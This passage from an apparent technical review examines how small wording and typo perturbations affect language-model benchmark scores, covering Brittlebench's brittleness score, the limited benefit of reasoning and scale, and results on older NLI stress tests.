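If two neighbours in a ranking of six models swap places, each moves by one, so the rank correlation is $\rho = 1-12/210$, or about 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Three swaps between separate pairs of neighbours would produce about the same correlation as typos did. Line breaks changed the order much more, although one would not expect them to matter.

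Some of these swaps in ranking would happen even if the questions weren't edited. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are less than two points apart on average, and GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so a new set of similar questions could also reverse their order. Romanou and colleagues don't report how often that would happen. Opus stayed ahead of GPT-5 on average under all fifteen perturbations.

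### Separating difficulty from wording

A model's answers vary between right and wrong for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question can get a right answer in one wording and a wrong one in another. Brittlebench separates the two with a standard result called the law of total variance. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $D$ be the question and let $P$ be its wording or layout, with the original counted as one version:

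$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term is the variance between questions. A tester calculates the share of versions the model got right for each question, then takes the variance of those shares. The second term is the variance within each question, averaged over all questions. The *brittleness score* is the second term divided by the sum of the two terms.

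Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Right answers | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.0 = 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The average share is 0.75, and each question is 0.25 away from it, so the variance between questions is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The average variance within questions is $(0+0.25)/2 = 0.125$. The total variance is 0.1875, and the brittleness score is $0.125/0.1875$, or two thirds. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the within-question variances and divide by the sum of the total variances.

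By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Model size made little difference to the share.

The brittleness score is a proportion, so it can rise while a model becomes more stable. A model that always gets 50 of 100 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of the wordings has a score of 21%. A better model that always gets 90 right and gets the other 10 right in half of the wordings has a score of 53%. It has half as many unstable questions, but its score is higher because the questions hardly differ in difficulty for it.

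Romanou and colleagues use this effect to explain why wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models have reached similar levels on these benchmarks, so the models now differ mainly in robustness. This explanation is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA, which has the hardest science questions in the set. ARC's school-level questions should be closer to saturation, yet most of the variance on ARC came from difficulty.

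Guessing could explain GPQA's high score better. If a model guesses among four options and its choice depends on the wording, it will get each question right in about a quarter of the wordings. All questions then look equally difficult, and the brittleness score approaches 100%. A high score can therefore mean that a benchmark is too easy or too hard for the models.

The score also includes ordinary variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once. If a model had answered question B four times in identical wording and got it right twice, the calculation would still give two thirds. They therefore describe the within-question part as an upper bound on the effect of wording. They set Opus to choose the most probable token each time, which reduces this variation, but Cho and colleagues' metamorphic tests of GPT-4 and Llama 3 had shown that answers to identical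 inputs can differ. Running each version several times would separate this variation from the effect of wording, but would take much more computation.

Adding harsher edits to Brittlebench would raise every model's score, so scores are comparable only within the benchmark. The scores also do not count cases where an edit changes one wrong answer into another.

### Reasoning as a remedy

A model that works through a question step by step might first reconstruct the intended wording. To test this, Romanou and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on the three most harmful word-level edits. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

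| | Unaltered | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

Reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy by only 0.41 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant because the analysis covered about 248,000 answers, but it has little practical value. The benefit looks even smaller in relative terms. Reasoning prevented some errors overall, but the edits increased errors by almost the same proportion with or without it. The share of wrong answers rose from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning, an increase of 35%, and from 6.98% to 9.36% with reasoning, an increase of 34%.

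The drops here are smaller than in the main results partly because this analysis leaves out questions where a program could not extract the model's answer from its output. If damaged prompts caused more such failures, the analysis misses that part of the harm.

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the perturbation doesn't also damage it. GPT-5 rated the reasoning about two points lower on a 100-point scale for perturbed questions, and answers were more often correct when the reasoning was rated higher. However, GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer. The instruction to ignore whether the model had answered correctly may not have worked, so the link between quality and accuracy could partly reflect GPT-5's access to the answer.

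Zhu, Zhang and colleagues later found, in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), that reasoning made the problem worse. They put one wrong character into 10% of the words in questions on reading, everyday physics, likely continuations of a text, and school maths. They tested models including GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, both with reasoning off and with it set to high. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks, in per cent.

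| Model | Unaltered | Keyboard typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos with high reasoning and 9.3 without reasoning. The test apparently used samples of only 100 questions, so part of this gap could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that more reasoning solves the problem. Spell-checking the text or asking a model to repair it didn't consistently help either, although Agrawal and colleagues had more success repairing damaged *instructions*.

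Zhu and colleagues think repair is difficult because a typo replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar fragments, which then draw attention away from the rest of the text. On maths problems with keyboard typos, they gave models the attention pattern from the clean text, the token vectors from the clean text, or both. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring only the vectors recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring only the attention made accuracy worse, probably because the model then attended to the right places but the tokens there were still wrong. Each figure comes from 100 questions and has a wide margin of error.

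The maths results may overstate how much the perturbations hurt performance. Of the four tasks, performance fell most on maths, and Zhu and colleagues report that numbers played the largest part in those failures. If their program also altered digits, it changed the problems themselves. A model that reads "21" where the original had "12" should give a different answer. Brittlebench avoids this by protecting equations and mathematical expressions from typos.

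Their evidence that broken tokens matter more than prompt length is also mixed. In a controlled test on 500 maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with harmless extra words, 64.2% with keyboard typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. The swaps split words as much as the typos did but lowered the score less than the extra words did. In the main experiment, swaps at the same rate lowered the same model's maths score from 69.8% to 42.0%. The large difference between the two experiments' results for swaps has no obvious explanation.

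### Does scale solve the problem?

Larger models usually score higher on ordinary benchmarks, but in Brittlebench, models about eight times larger lost only about two points less to the worst word-level edit, and the intervals overlap. Qwen3 lost 9.3 points with 4 billion parameters and 7.5 with 32 billion, while Llama 3.1 lost 9.4 with 8 billion and 7.1 with 70 billion. Qwen3's losses from padding did not show this trend, since the middle-sized model lost the most.

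Zhu and colleagues found that model size helped more on maths. With swapped letters, a 70-billion-parameter model lost 13 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly 28. *LANTERN*, however, reports no clear link between size and robustness. Kodavali and Singh put typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, the largest, lost 9.8% on a set of long reasoning problems, while Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters improved slightly.

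That comparison is unfair to the larger model. A small model that mostly guesses has few correct answers to lose, and its score can rise slightly by chance. The models also come from different families with different training data. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models did badly because they trained largely on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few typos. They found that larger models within one family were slightly more robust to repeated letters on MMLU.

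They also edited the answer options. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly improved accuracy on most benchmarks, perhaps because it removed a tempting wrong answer. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" lowered accuracy more than any other edit to the options, except on the reasoning problems, where accuracy rose. This edit makes the question harder, so the drop doesn't show that the models were distracted by an irrelevant change. A model that recognises Jupiter as the largest planet can pick it without considering the other options, whereas "None of these" is right only if every other option is wrong.

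Accuracy alone can also understate the effect of perturbations. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French questions containing small errors. Keyboard typos at the higher of two intensities lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Larger models in the same family lost less accuracy, but their Brier scores rose at least as much. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers, so a larger model may keep its answer while its probabilities get worse.

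A high score on clean inputs does not guarantee robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models identify what a user wants from a short message. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean messages, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The two models are about the same size, so the difference must come from something else, probably training. The test used 500 messages and one random set of typos, so the factor of nine is approximate.

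These results suggest that scale reduces the harm from typos but doesn't remove it, and that training also matters. The results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 aren't direct evidence about scale, because their developers haven't published the models' sizes. Because GPT-5 was run at the minimal setting, it's also unclear how it would do with the longer reasoning it can use on hard questions. A large improvement seems unlikely given the results for Opus and GPT-5.4, but those are different models.

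GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these experiments. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested two other models newer than GPT-5 on predicting what a program will do. GPT-5.2 got 99.1% right on the original tasks, but its robustness measure fell by 19.5 on perturbed ones. Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same original accuracy, but its robustness measure rose by 0.25. Although these tasks don't test language understanding, the results show that two leading models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in robustness.

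### Language models on the 2018 stress tests

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, ran the older tests on newer models. They fine-tuned 19 transformers with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and, for each test, reported the best score among models that scored at least 85% on ordinary data. On the 2018 NLI stress tests, these best scores ranged from 76.8% to 90.6%. The lowest was 14.4 points below the same model's score on ordinary data, and the highest was only 0.9 points below. RoBERTa had scored 59.0% on the negation test in 2020, so the best models had clearly improved. But the best score on each test may come from a different model, so no single model necessarily did this well on all of them.

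Decoy sentences still caused errors. The best F1 was 85.0 on AddOneSent and 84.1 on AddSent, about nine or ten points below the same models' scores on ordinary questions. On CheckList's tests for duplicate questions, larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off. All the models scored above 89% on the ordinary data, but none scored above 95% on even half of the CheckList tests.

Like BERT, all of these models had been fine-tuned for one task. Gupta and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on NLI, using a prompt with a few examples. It scored below 70% on ordinary NLI data, under their threshold for a meaningful stress test, and failed most of the difficult NLI sets. Other prompted models of that period had similar trouble with negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) used NLI sets in which "not" changes the correct label, unlike the tautologies of 2018, and found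 that larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones and that the largest did worse in many cases.

There appear to be no published scores for GPT-5, Opus 4.5 or any later prompted model on the six 2018 sets. Testing these models would be easy, since the sets and their labels are public. But a high score would be hard to interpret, because the sets have been online for years and could be in the models' training data. A fairer test would use the 2018 rules with new premises and tautologies.
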